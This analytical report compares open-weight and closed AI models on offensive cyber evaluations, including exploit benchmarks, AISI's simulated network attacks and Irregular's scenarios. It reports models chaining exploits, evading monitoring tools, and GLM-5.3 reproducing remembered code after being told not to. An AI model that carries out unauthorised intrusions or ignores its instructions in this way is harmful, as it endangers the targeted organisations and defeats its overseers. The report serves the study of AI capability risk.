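In other trials, Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. This is harder than ExploitBench, because nobody told the model where to look. In one session, the model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and the software of network-facing devices.

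A further trial used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version. The researchers gave it public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and it combined the two flaws into an exploit for a system with an ARM processor. The model worked for eight hours, needed 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 in fees. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic* adds that the exploit got past pointer authentication, a hardware-backed defence designed to stop attackers from redirecting a program.

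Human experts chose the targets in these trials and could recognise a promising result, so the trials measure what a skilled person can do with GLM-5.3. The trials are also hand-picked successes, with no closed model doing the same work for comparison. They prove that the model can contribute to such exploits, but without a count of failed sessions, readers cannot judge how often an attacker could rely on it. The 20 minutes still matter if expert labour limits the number of attacks, as argued in the previous section, because an expert who spends 20 minutes per exploit can produce far more of them than one who spends days.

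Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Tom's Hardware points out that it sells closed models, is considering a stock market listing and has been calling for regulation. A finding that a freely available competitor is dangerous could help with all three. But the study also shows Anthropic's customers that a free model rivals one it had reserved for selected organisations, which is bad publicity for Anthropic's own model. Other testers can check the ExploitBench result because that test is public. They cannot check the Binary Exploitation result, and the trials with researchers depended partly on the people involved.

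### CAISI's assessment of the same model

CAISI, which has no model to sell, had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This is consistent with Anthropic's result. Mythos Preview came out in April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The leading models had improved since April, so a model that equalled Mythos Preview in August was about four months behind them.

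CAISI's scores on individual benchmarks suggest that GLM-5.3's weakness is finishing exploits. IlSoftware.it reports that CAISI used four benchmarks, and that GLM-5.3 scored 40.4% on SEC-bench Pro, 9.4% on ExploitGym and 7.7% on a test based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing open-source software. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* includes the scores OpenAI has published for its own closed models on two of these benchmarks. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5 for verified defenders.

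| Test | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% (Z.ai's figure) | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 40.4% (CAISI's figure) | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | 9.4% (CAISI's figure) | 26.0% | 39.5% |

GLM-5.3 is level with the closed models on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. On ExploitGym, where the model must turn a flaw into unauthorised code execution, GLM-5.3 scores roughly a third as high as GPT-5.5. This pattern is more informative than the exact gaps, which are unreliable because different organisations ran the tests with different settings and OpenAI knows better than anyone how to get good results from its own models.

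Results on ExploitGym also suggest that GLM-5.3's match with Mythos Preview is limited. The benchmark's 898 flaws come from many open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). The model receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, then has to gain privileges it should not have and use them to fetch a hidden flag. Cheng and colleagues allowed two hours per attempt and switched off some of the targets' usual defences. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, or 17%, and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview's total rises to 226 with attempts that exploited a different flaw from the intended one, which would be just as useful to an attacker. CAISI's figure of 9.4% for GLM-5.3 would put it well above Opus 4.6 and well below Mythos Preview. CAISI may have used stricter settings, but GLM-5.3 may also be closer to Mythos Preview on V8 than on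 software in general.

Even with that reservation, the capability spread sooner than Anthropic had expected. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to twelve months, but it took less than four, at least on ExploitBench.

### Z.ai's own figures

Z.ai itself published GLM-5.3's CyberGym score when it announced the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the score beat Anthropic's Fable 5, and SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SC Media adds that GLM-5.3 did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests. The leading models now score within a few points of one another on CyberGym, so the test no longer separates them well.

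In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the model's cyber ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected during the later stages of training. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true, since practice at finding flaws may have unexpectedly improved the model's ability to exploit them. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests. Anthropic's Binary Exploitation results, in which GLM-5.2 scored zero, also suggest an improvement.

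Z.ai also says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, of which it rated 1,097 as medium to high severity. Some were around 40 years old. Such counts are hard to interpret until others have checked the findings. A post by the company Noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, notes that CyberGym's own search for new flaws produced 759 crashes, which manual checking reduced to nine confirmed zero-days. Z.ai may well have filtered its count more carefully, but even a modest error rate would change the total by hundreds.

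### Answers from memory

A model can also do well on these tests because it remembers the software. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular then reviewed the successful runs and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of them (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version. In some runs, memory provided an early clue, but in others it only supported something the model had already worked out, so at most about 80% of the successes depended on memory.

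Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memory does not necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models. But it does make scores overstate how well models can find unknown flaws in unfamiliar code, such as a company's private software. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the knowledge is in the weights.

ExploitBench may have a related problem, because the flaws it uses are public, and so are exploits for some of them. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about three months after the test's first results appeared, so its training data could have included more discussion of those flaws than Mythos Preview's did. There is no direct evidence that this happened. CAISI did notice something similar with GLM-5.2 in ordinary programming. The model did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI had built, even though CAISI rated the two as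 similar on cyber tasks. This objection applies less to the finding about newly discovered browser flaws, because nobody had written about those flaws.

The best evidence that memory isn't the whole explanation comes from a test on newly generated targets. The Israeli firm A Security created web applications, planted 14 flaws in each, and added realistic defences such as firewalls and request limits. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the five closed models tested from Google, xAI and OpenAI, also found 86%.

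With 14 flaws, the difference between 86% and 93% is a single flaw. A Security did not include any Anthropic model, and it sells the system in which it ran the models. But no model could have seen these applications in training, and the open-weight models were competitive with the closed ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which led this test, scored zero on Anthropic's control-flow hijacks. Attacking a web application and taking over a compiled program are very different tasks, so open-weight models could have caught up on one but not the other.

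### From exploits to whole operations

None of these tests requires a model to run an operation. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the model begins with a known flaw in a single program, so it has no machines to choose among and no passwords to keep track of. In A Security's test, the firm's software gave each model a list of 100 leads to work through, so the model did not have to choose where to start.

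Building an exploit takes some persistence, as the eight hours of work by GLM-5.3-Flash suggest, but it provides unusually good feedback, which much of a network intrusion does not. The program crashes or keeps running, and the value the model reads from memory is right or wrong, so most mistakes show up quickly. Failing tests exposed mistakes in a similar way in the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues studied.

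Scores on narrower tests can overstate or understate how far a model gets on AISI's simulated company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the 70 narrow tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the network. Kimi K3 finished none of the 41 exploits, yet it completed the 32-step network attack once, so that attack evidently does not depend on the kind of exploit that ExploitBench measures. AISI cautions that when a model stalls partway through, its progress alone does not show whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of what it was doing. Testers could find out by setting that step as a separate task.

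## A 32-step attack on a simulated company network

AISI calls its simulated company network The Last Ones. Since late 2025, it has tested most of the leading models on the same 32 steps with the same token limit. This makes the test the most direct comparison of open-weight and closed models on a long attack.

The agent starts inside the network. TechInformed describes the steps as checkpoints along a largely fixed route. The agent first surveys the network and attacks a web application. It then steals credentials, moves between machines, reverse-engineers a program and exploits a command-and-control system, which is software that intruders use to direct machines they have taken over. Near the end, it tampers with the pipeline that builds and releases the company's software, then copies out data. Later checkpoints require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a run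 that stops at step 16 has probably done well under half the work.

AISI normally gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, but some of the older averages are based on less data. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reported the first completion, the averages for Opus 4.5 beyond 10 million tokens came from five runs.

### Steps reached and attacks completed

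Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of its ten runs in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later reported six in ten for Mythos Preview and three in ten for GPT-5.5. Both increases could be due to chance. If a model finishes about half of its runs, two sets of ten will differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

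| Model | Kind | Average steps, out of 32 | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | About level with GLM-5.2 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | None of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 22 (in April) | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | No figure | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None |
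| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The figures for Kimi K3 and the leading American models come from UK AISI and CAISI, which don't name the American models in their text. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI's chart from the same month shows GPT-5.6 Sol first and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 second, both reaching close to step 32 on average. These may be the unnamed models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model DeepSeek V4-Pro was compared with, was already behind the best closed models at cyber tasks when Anthropic released it.

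We can also estimate from the table how far the failed runs got. Kimi K3's ten runs total about 170 steps, and the completed run took 32, so the other nine averaged about 15. The same calculation gives an average of about 18 for Mythos Preview's seven failures in April. Opus 4.6, which failed every time, averaged 16. These three rather different models therefore failed at about the same point on average. There may be a hard stretch in the middle of the attack that stops most runs, and that Kimi K3 got through once. But the averages could hide a wide spread, since a model that failed half the time at step 8 and half the time at step 24 would also average 16. If the 28.5-step average belongs to the two models with six and seven completions, their failed runs reached about step 22 on average, which is beyond that stretch.

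### More tokens, and where GLM-5.2 stalls

AISI's plot of average steps completed against tokens spent shows that Mythos Preview was still advancing when it reached its budget of 100 million tokens. AISI expects that it would have gone further with a larger budget, so an attacker who spent more tokens could exceed its 22 steps.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. It then stalled, while Opus 4.6 reached step 16 on average. The fast start suggests that GLM-5.2 had no trouble with the tools or the general idea of the task. It also means that the model had most likely used only a modest part of its token budget when it stalled, so a shortage of tokens is unlikely to be the cause.

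Both open-weight models in that comparison did worse on the range than their scores on single skills would suggest. GLM-5.2 performed at the level of Opus 4.6 on single skills but at the level of Opus 4.5 on the range, while DeepSeek V4-Pro went from the level of Opus 4.5 to below Sonnet 4.5. AISI reports broadly similar results on its other ranges, but it treats the range results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

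AISI leaves open whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it couldn't sustain a long attack. Its match with Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks suggests the second explanation, since the two models should have got equally far if skill were all that mattered. However, an average over 70 tasks could hide one weak skill, which would be enough to stop a run on a fixed route. Outside evidence also points to the second explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that, on a separate set of long attack scenarios, the model often managed the reconnaissance or an early exploit but failed to build on it, and it solved none of the scenarios. Irregular found that Kimi K3 was much better at keeping track of its position and recovering from setbacks.

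Clark has another explanation. He thinks that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than the best closed models, and he suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 towards popular benchmarks. Such tuning would explain why a model does well on public tests and badly on AISI's. It explains a difference between two of AISI's own tests less well, unless practice on public hacking puzzles helps with the narrow tasks but not with the range. That is quite possible, because the narrow tasks are much more like those puzzles.

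### What ten runs can establish

Ten runs are too few to estimate completion rates precisely, and the exact 95% confidence intervals for the three models' true rates all overlap. The interval is under 1% to about 45% for Kimi K3, and roughly 26% to 88% and 35% to 93% for the two leading American models.

Fisher's exact test is a more direct comparison, giving the probability of a split at least this uneven if two models had the same true rate. For Kimi K3's one completion in ten, that probability is about 0.06 against six in ten and about 0.02 against seven in ten. Pooling the two leading models, for 13 completions in 20, lowers it to about 0.007. These comparisons slightly overstate the closed models' advantage, because UK AISI and CAISI selected them as the best performers, and the best of several models has usually had some luck. Even so, it would be odd to conclude that Kimi K3 finishes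 the attack as often as they do.

Comparing Kimi K3's completions in July with Mythos Preview's three in ten from April gives a p-value of about 0.58. On completions alone, Kimi K3 was therefore statistically indistinguishable from Mythos Preview, the closed model that had alarmed governments in the spring. It was also indistinguishable from GLM-5.2, which never completed the attack.

The average number of steps contains more information than the count of completions, because a run that reaches step 25 differs from one that reaches step 5 even though both failed. To see how the two measures fit together, assume again that every step has the same chance of success p, and also that a run ends at its first failure. (This is an illustration, and real agents can retry.) The average number of steps completed is then

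p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

and the chance of finishing is the last term. An average of 17 steps requires p to be about 95.8%, which implies finishing about 25% of the time. An average of 28.5 requires about 99.3% and implies about 80%.

Kimi K3 completed one run, fewer than the 2.5 this predicts, but a model with a true completion rate of 25% would complete at most one of ten runs about a quarter of the time. A model with a true rate of 80% would complete six or fewer about 12% of the time. Neither result alone contradicts the assumption of equal steps.

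All the models erred on the same side, however.

| Model | Average steps | Completions expected if all steps were equal | Completions observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0.8 of 10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 of 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 of 10 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 4.6 of 10 | 3 |
| Two leading US models | 28.5 | 15.9 of 20 | 13 |

There were 17 completions in total, compared with the 26 expected if every step were equally hard. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, provided that the 28.5 steps and the 13 completions belong to the same two models. The most likely reason is that the later steps are harder, as TechInformed's description suggests. The average number of steps a model completes therefore overstates how close it is to finishing, more so for a model stuck in the middle than for one that already gets near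 the end.

The same illustration gives a rough idea of how much the averages could vary by luck. The 11.5-step gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models is about two and a half times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, which is fairly good evidence that the gap is real. The six-step gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 is only a little larger than the standard error. Kimi K3 is probably the better of the two, since it also did better on ExploitBench, but ten runs each on this range would not settle it.

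### Whether AISI's tests underrate open-weight models

AISI writes that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates open weight models’ maximum capability", because it made no special effort to elicit it. A company or criminal group that relied on GLM-5.2 would spend weeks adjusting the harness to suit the model.

The results may also depend on how the testers accessed the models. AISI ran the open-weight models through outside hosting companies instead of the developers' own services, and hosts can differ in how they compress and configure a model. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. They could run only some of their evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they labelled the results preliminary. Kimi K3's safeguards, however, did not stop it from attempting the attack.

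The token limit could also put wordy models at a disadvantage. Because a harness resends the record at every turn, a model that writes at length uses up its 100 million tokens in fewer turns. If Kimi K3 is wordy, it may have run out of tokens while still making progress. For some purposes, a spending limit would be fairer, because a full run of GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much as one of Opus 4.6. But a larger budget would probably have changed little for GLM-5.2, since it stalled early.

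CAISI rates GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is higher than GLM-5.2 ranked on The Last Ones. This does not clearly support the critics, because the CAISI results described in the previous section came from exploit-building and hacking puzzles, and AISI also found the two models level on short tasks. The agencies' results conflict only if short tasks and long attacks measure the same thing. Irregular used its own scenarios, and GLM-5.2 got stuck in much the same way, which also counts against the critics.

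A test that slightly underestimates a model's skill can greatly underestimate how often the model completes the attack. Assuming the same failure rate at every step, Kimi K3 fails at 4.2% of steps. If a better harness halved that rate, the model's average would rise from 17 steps to 23, and its completion rate from 25% to about 51%. Nobody has shown that a better harness would do this for Kimi K3, and better harnesses would presumably help the closed models too. But AISI's word "slightly" is less reassuring about completion rates than about average steps.

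AISI could resolve the dispute with fairly little effort by letting the developers of open-weight models, or outside enthusiasts, supply their own harness and settings for one set of runs, and publishing the results alongside those from its own setup.

### An undefended network with a planted route

Other critics think the range makes every model look too dangerous. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also built a route into the range, so persistence is always the right choice. In a real network, an agent would have to judge whether any route exists and when to give up.

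Given these limits, UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it and gives it access to the network. AISI used almost the same words about Mythos Preview in April. Many small organisations fit that description, so the conclusion is worrying, but it does not extend to a bank with a security team on duty.

These features matter less for comparing models, because every model attacks the same easy network. But they could still hide the difference between a model that succeeds by trying everything and one that succeeds by choosing carefully. Both would get the same score on this range, though the careful one would do better against defenders. Because AISI did not penalise noise, its results don't show which kind of model Kimi K3 is, or whether closed models are any quieter.

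The two criticisms don't cancel out, because they affect different conclusions. Poor elicitation would mean the gap between open-weight and closed models is smaller than it looks, and an undefended range would mean all of the models are further from successfully attacking a well-run company than the results suggest.

### Cooling Tower and Zero Energy

Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 completed it in their first evaluations. These results are weak evidence about the models' ability to attack industrial equipment, because Mythos Preview got stuck in the office IT part of the range and never had a proper chance at the rest.

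In April, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it began building harder ones. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has three separately administered Windows environments, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that monitors the machines for malicious activity. It has no deliberately planted attack route, and AISI tells the agent only to gain administrative control of the research environment.

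Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

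GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. It succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its true success rate above about 74%, with 95% confidence. Its median run took 15.4 hours and 73 million tokens, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier.

If The Decoder read the chart correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model on The Last Ones and came close to finishing it on average. It never reached the objective on Zero Energy. The Last Ones is therefore nearly too easy to measure the best closed models, and an open-weight model that matched them there could still be far behind. AISI saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

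Zero Energy has weaknesses of its own. A configuration mistake let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no passwords. Presumably GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and failed anyway, so the mistake affects the absolute result more than the comparison between the models. AISI also had to turn off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network is small and has no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company. Most importantly, no person or AI system responded to what the automatic defensive software found.

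The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, is more guarded. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He adds that many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. That seems right to the extent that real companies commonly have old and forgotten machines, since Zero Energy has none.

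### The missing results for GLM-5.3

The published results for Zero Energy include no open-weight models. AISI plans to test models from other companies on it, and the next version will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027, but this projection is based on how long open-weight models have lagged behind closed ones in the past and uses no results from open-weight models on the range.

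GLM-5.3 also appears to have no published result on The Last Ones, a more serious omission because its weights are already public. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it as the top open-weight model on the cyber index of the research group Epoch AI, which matches CAISI's assessment. By the autumn, then, the model with the best open-weight score on AISI's range was no longer the strongest open-weight model.

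GLM-5.3's exploit scores are a poor substitute for testing it on this attack, since Kimi K3's one completion suggests that the route depends mostly on skills other than exploit writing. If GLM-5.3 still stalled near step 11, where GLM-5.2 did, the case for a lack of staying power would be much stronger. If it went well past that point, Z.ai's training would have improved more than just exploit writing. Ten attempts would still leave its completion rate uncertain by tens of percentage points.

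## Other simulated networks, with and without defenders

The Last Ones is a single network with a planted route, so a model's result there may be a poor guide to long attacks in general. Several other groups have built their own networks and tested both open-weight and closed models on them. A closed model leads in every test, but the lead ranges from slight to very large, depending partly on how the testers score the models.

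### Scenarios based on real break-ins

Irregular has the longest record of such tests. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company starts from a real incident and maps the decisions the intruders faced as an attack tree, a diagram whose branches are the possible routes and whose nodes list what an intruder needs before going further. Irregular then builds a new network that involves the same kinds of choices. A model has to pick its own route and abandon it if it leads nowhere, whereas the route through The Last Ones is largely fixed.

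Some scenarios also include simulated employees who reply to messages. Some employees are more suspicious than others, so a model that tries to deceive them has to keep its story consistent over several exchanges. In other scenarios, the model must find a password in a meeting recording. The networks include monitoring tools that react to the intruder.

Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so no model should have seen them in training. This matters for GLM-5.3, which relied heavily on remembered code when Irregular asked it to find planted flaws. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to, according to Help Net Security. Keeping the scenarios private also means outsiders can't judge how hard each one is or check the scoring. Irregular warns that its tools for tracking how errors build up over a long run are coarse.

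At the end of 2025, no model that Irregular had publicly evaluated had completed a scenario. Closed models began to do so in early 2026. In August, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete one, and about two months later GLM-5.3 had completed three, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

| Model | Kind | Scenarios completed at least once | Average success per attempt |
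|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Closed | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Closed | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 9 of 10 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 12 of 12 | No figure |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | None | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | At least 1 | No figure |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 3 of 13 | At most 23% |

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Realtid reports the result for Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model. The last figure for GLM-5.3 is calculated. A model that completes three of 13 scenarios succeeds in 23% of its attempts if it never fails at those three, and in fewer if it sometimes does. With five attempts per scenario and only one success in each of the three, the average success rate would be under 5%.

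The number of scenarios changed between assessments, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the change seems to have made little difference to averages. When Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, it put GPT-5.6 Sol at 27%, almost the same as the 28% it had reported before.

If the sets were equally hard, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.003 for a split as uneven as GLM-5.3's three of 13 against GPT-6 Astra's nine of 10. GPT-6 Astra is therefore almost certainly better at these scenarios. The same test gives about 0.10 for GLM-5.3 against GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much weaker evidence of a difference. But even if GLM-5.3 always succeeded at its three scenarios, its average would be below GPT-5.6 Sol's. GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 could easily be due to chance.

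### When the closed models started to succeed

Irregular's reports don't quite agree on which closed model made progress first. Its *Model Evaluation* reports found that neither GPT-5.2-Codex nor the later GPT-5.3-Codex completed any scenarios. But Help Net Security reports that the closed models' progress began with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Irregular's assessment of GLM-5.2, which completed nothing, also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger end-to-end results.

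The simplest explanation is that Irregular retested GPT-5.2 in 2026, perhaps with a better harness or more attempts, and the model completed scenarios it had failed earlier. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex are different models from GPT-5.2, tuned for programming. If retesting GPT-5.2 produced the first completions, the scores of zero at the end of 2025 partly reflected how well Irregular could get the models to work.

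A model can also score zero because its runs are cut short. Irregular allowed GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) per run, and it's unclear whether the model ever reached that limit. But on AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours, so stopping every run after a day would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. Such a short limit penalises slow, persistent models, and the results are poor evidence about attacks that last for days.

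### Whether the missing ingredient is reliability

Irregular judges that Kimi K3 trails the best closed models more in reliability than in knowledge. Its figures for OpenAI's models support the idea that the two don't always go together. Besides the scenarios, Irregular has a suite of 22 shorter tasks, called Atomic Challenges, in three areas. In the table below, evasion means avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools. Where a cell has two figures, the second comes from the later comparison with GPT-6 Astra.

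| Average success | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks, short tasks | 100% | 98%, later 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, short tasks | 92% | 91%, later 85% | 100% |
| Evasion, short tasks | 54% | 56%, later 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench, whole scenarios | No figure | 28%, later 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed a short network task, but it failed nearly three quarters of its attempts at whole scenarios. It evidently had most of the skills it needed. Irregular writes that the model's performance fell when a task required consistent reasoning over a long run or quick decisions.

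GPT-6 Astra's improvement also looks mostly like a gain in reliability. It completed only one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had completed. That scenario was one of ten, so it can have added at most 10 percentage points to the average, which rose by 32. At least 22 points therefore came from scenarios that earlier OpenAI models had completed at least once.

The evidence on open-weight models is more limited. Irregular says that GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on short tasks. But it mentions only three tasks that GLM-5.2 solved, whereas GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 medium and hard tasks at least once. If GLM-5.2 solved only those three, it lacked a great deal of basic skill and the diagnosis would be wrong for that model. The diagnosis stands if the three were just its most impressive successes, and AISI's finding that GLM-5.2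 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks makes this more likely.

For Kimi K3, Irregular relies on the model's behaviour during its runs, describing how it adapted publicly known exploits to new environments and checked each stage before moving on. This is informative, but it is a judgement about transcripts and is less direct than testing the failed steps separately.

Results on a third suite, FrontierCyber, suggest that skill also matters. Its targets are current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws, and the model has to reach a stated objective, such as running its own code on the system. GPT-6 Astra achieved 86 of 226 objectives and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 34. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 achieved none, although Irregular saw useful partial work from both. Their zero scores don't show whether they lacked the skill or lost track of the task.

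Irregular assessed the OpenAI models together with OpenAI, and it tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber restrictions that apply to ordinary users. It hosted GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 itself. OpenAI's involvement may have given its models an advantage, but that advantage would have to be very large to explain the difference between three scenarios and nine.

### The Vals test and partial credit

The gap between open-weight and closed models was much smaller in a test by the evaluation company Vals that WIRED reported in November 2026. The test used two simulated company networks. In one, the model had to break in through a public website. In the other, it had to compromise one company to reach another's systems. According to Mediafax, a restricted OpenAI model, which it identifies as GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, completed about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model completed 73%.

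On the second, harder network, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek completed 21 (68%). The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* states that the overall percentages are averages over the two tests, which implies scores on the easier network of about 75% for the OpenAI model and 78% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek seems to have been slightly ahead there, which fits Mediafax's remark that it matched or slightly beat the American model in some trials.

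The overall gap of eight percentage points is the average of a small DeepSeek lead on one network and a 19-point deficit on the other. DeepSeek trailed on the network where the attack was longer and more complicated, which would fit if open-weight models' main weakness is sustaining a long attack. But two networks are too few to establish a pattern. The OpenAI model also scored higher on the harder network than on the easier one, so the percentages can't measure difficulty in the same way on both.

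Counting objectives also makes the models look closer than counting finished attacks would. Suppose the 31 objectives in the harder network were equally difficult steps in a fixed order, as in the earlier illustration for The Last Ones, and the totals of 27 and 21 completed objectives were averages over many runs. The OpenAI model would then fail at about 0.9% of the objectives it attempted, and DeepSeek at about 2.6%.

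| | OpenAI's restricted model | DeepSeek | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives completed, out of 31 | 87% | 68% | 19 points |
| Implied chance of completing all 31 | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| Implied chance of completing an attack twice as long | 58% | 20% | 38 points |

Real runs are more complicated, and some of Vals's objectives may not depend on one another. But partial credit understates the effect of a higher failure rate, because a run that fails late still earns most of the points. The same is true of The Last Ones, where Kimi K3 averaged 60% as many steps as the two leading American models but completed the attack only 15% as often.

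Completions are most useful for comparing models when at least one model succeeds fairly often. They could not be used to distinguish GLM-5.2 from Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, because neither model ever finished it.

Which score matters more depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who steals files from every machine along the way still benefits from a run that stops at objective 21. But if the attacker breaks into a supplier only to reach one of its customers, as in the second Vals network, the run gains little unless it gets into the customer's network.

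The restricted OpenAI model performed best in the test, but stronger closed models may exist. Alex Zenla, a co-founder of the security company Edera, told WIRED that open-weight models can already contribute to advanced attacks, but that American laboratories might have stronger unreleased systems, according to Mediafax. Each run cost no more than $46 in token charges, even for the OpenAI model, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. Vals's attacks were therefore probably a good deal shorter, although token prices differ between models.

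### Eight networks and repeated attempts

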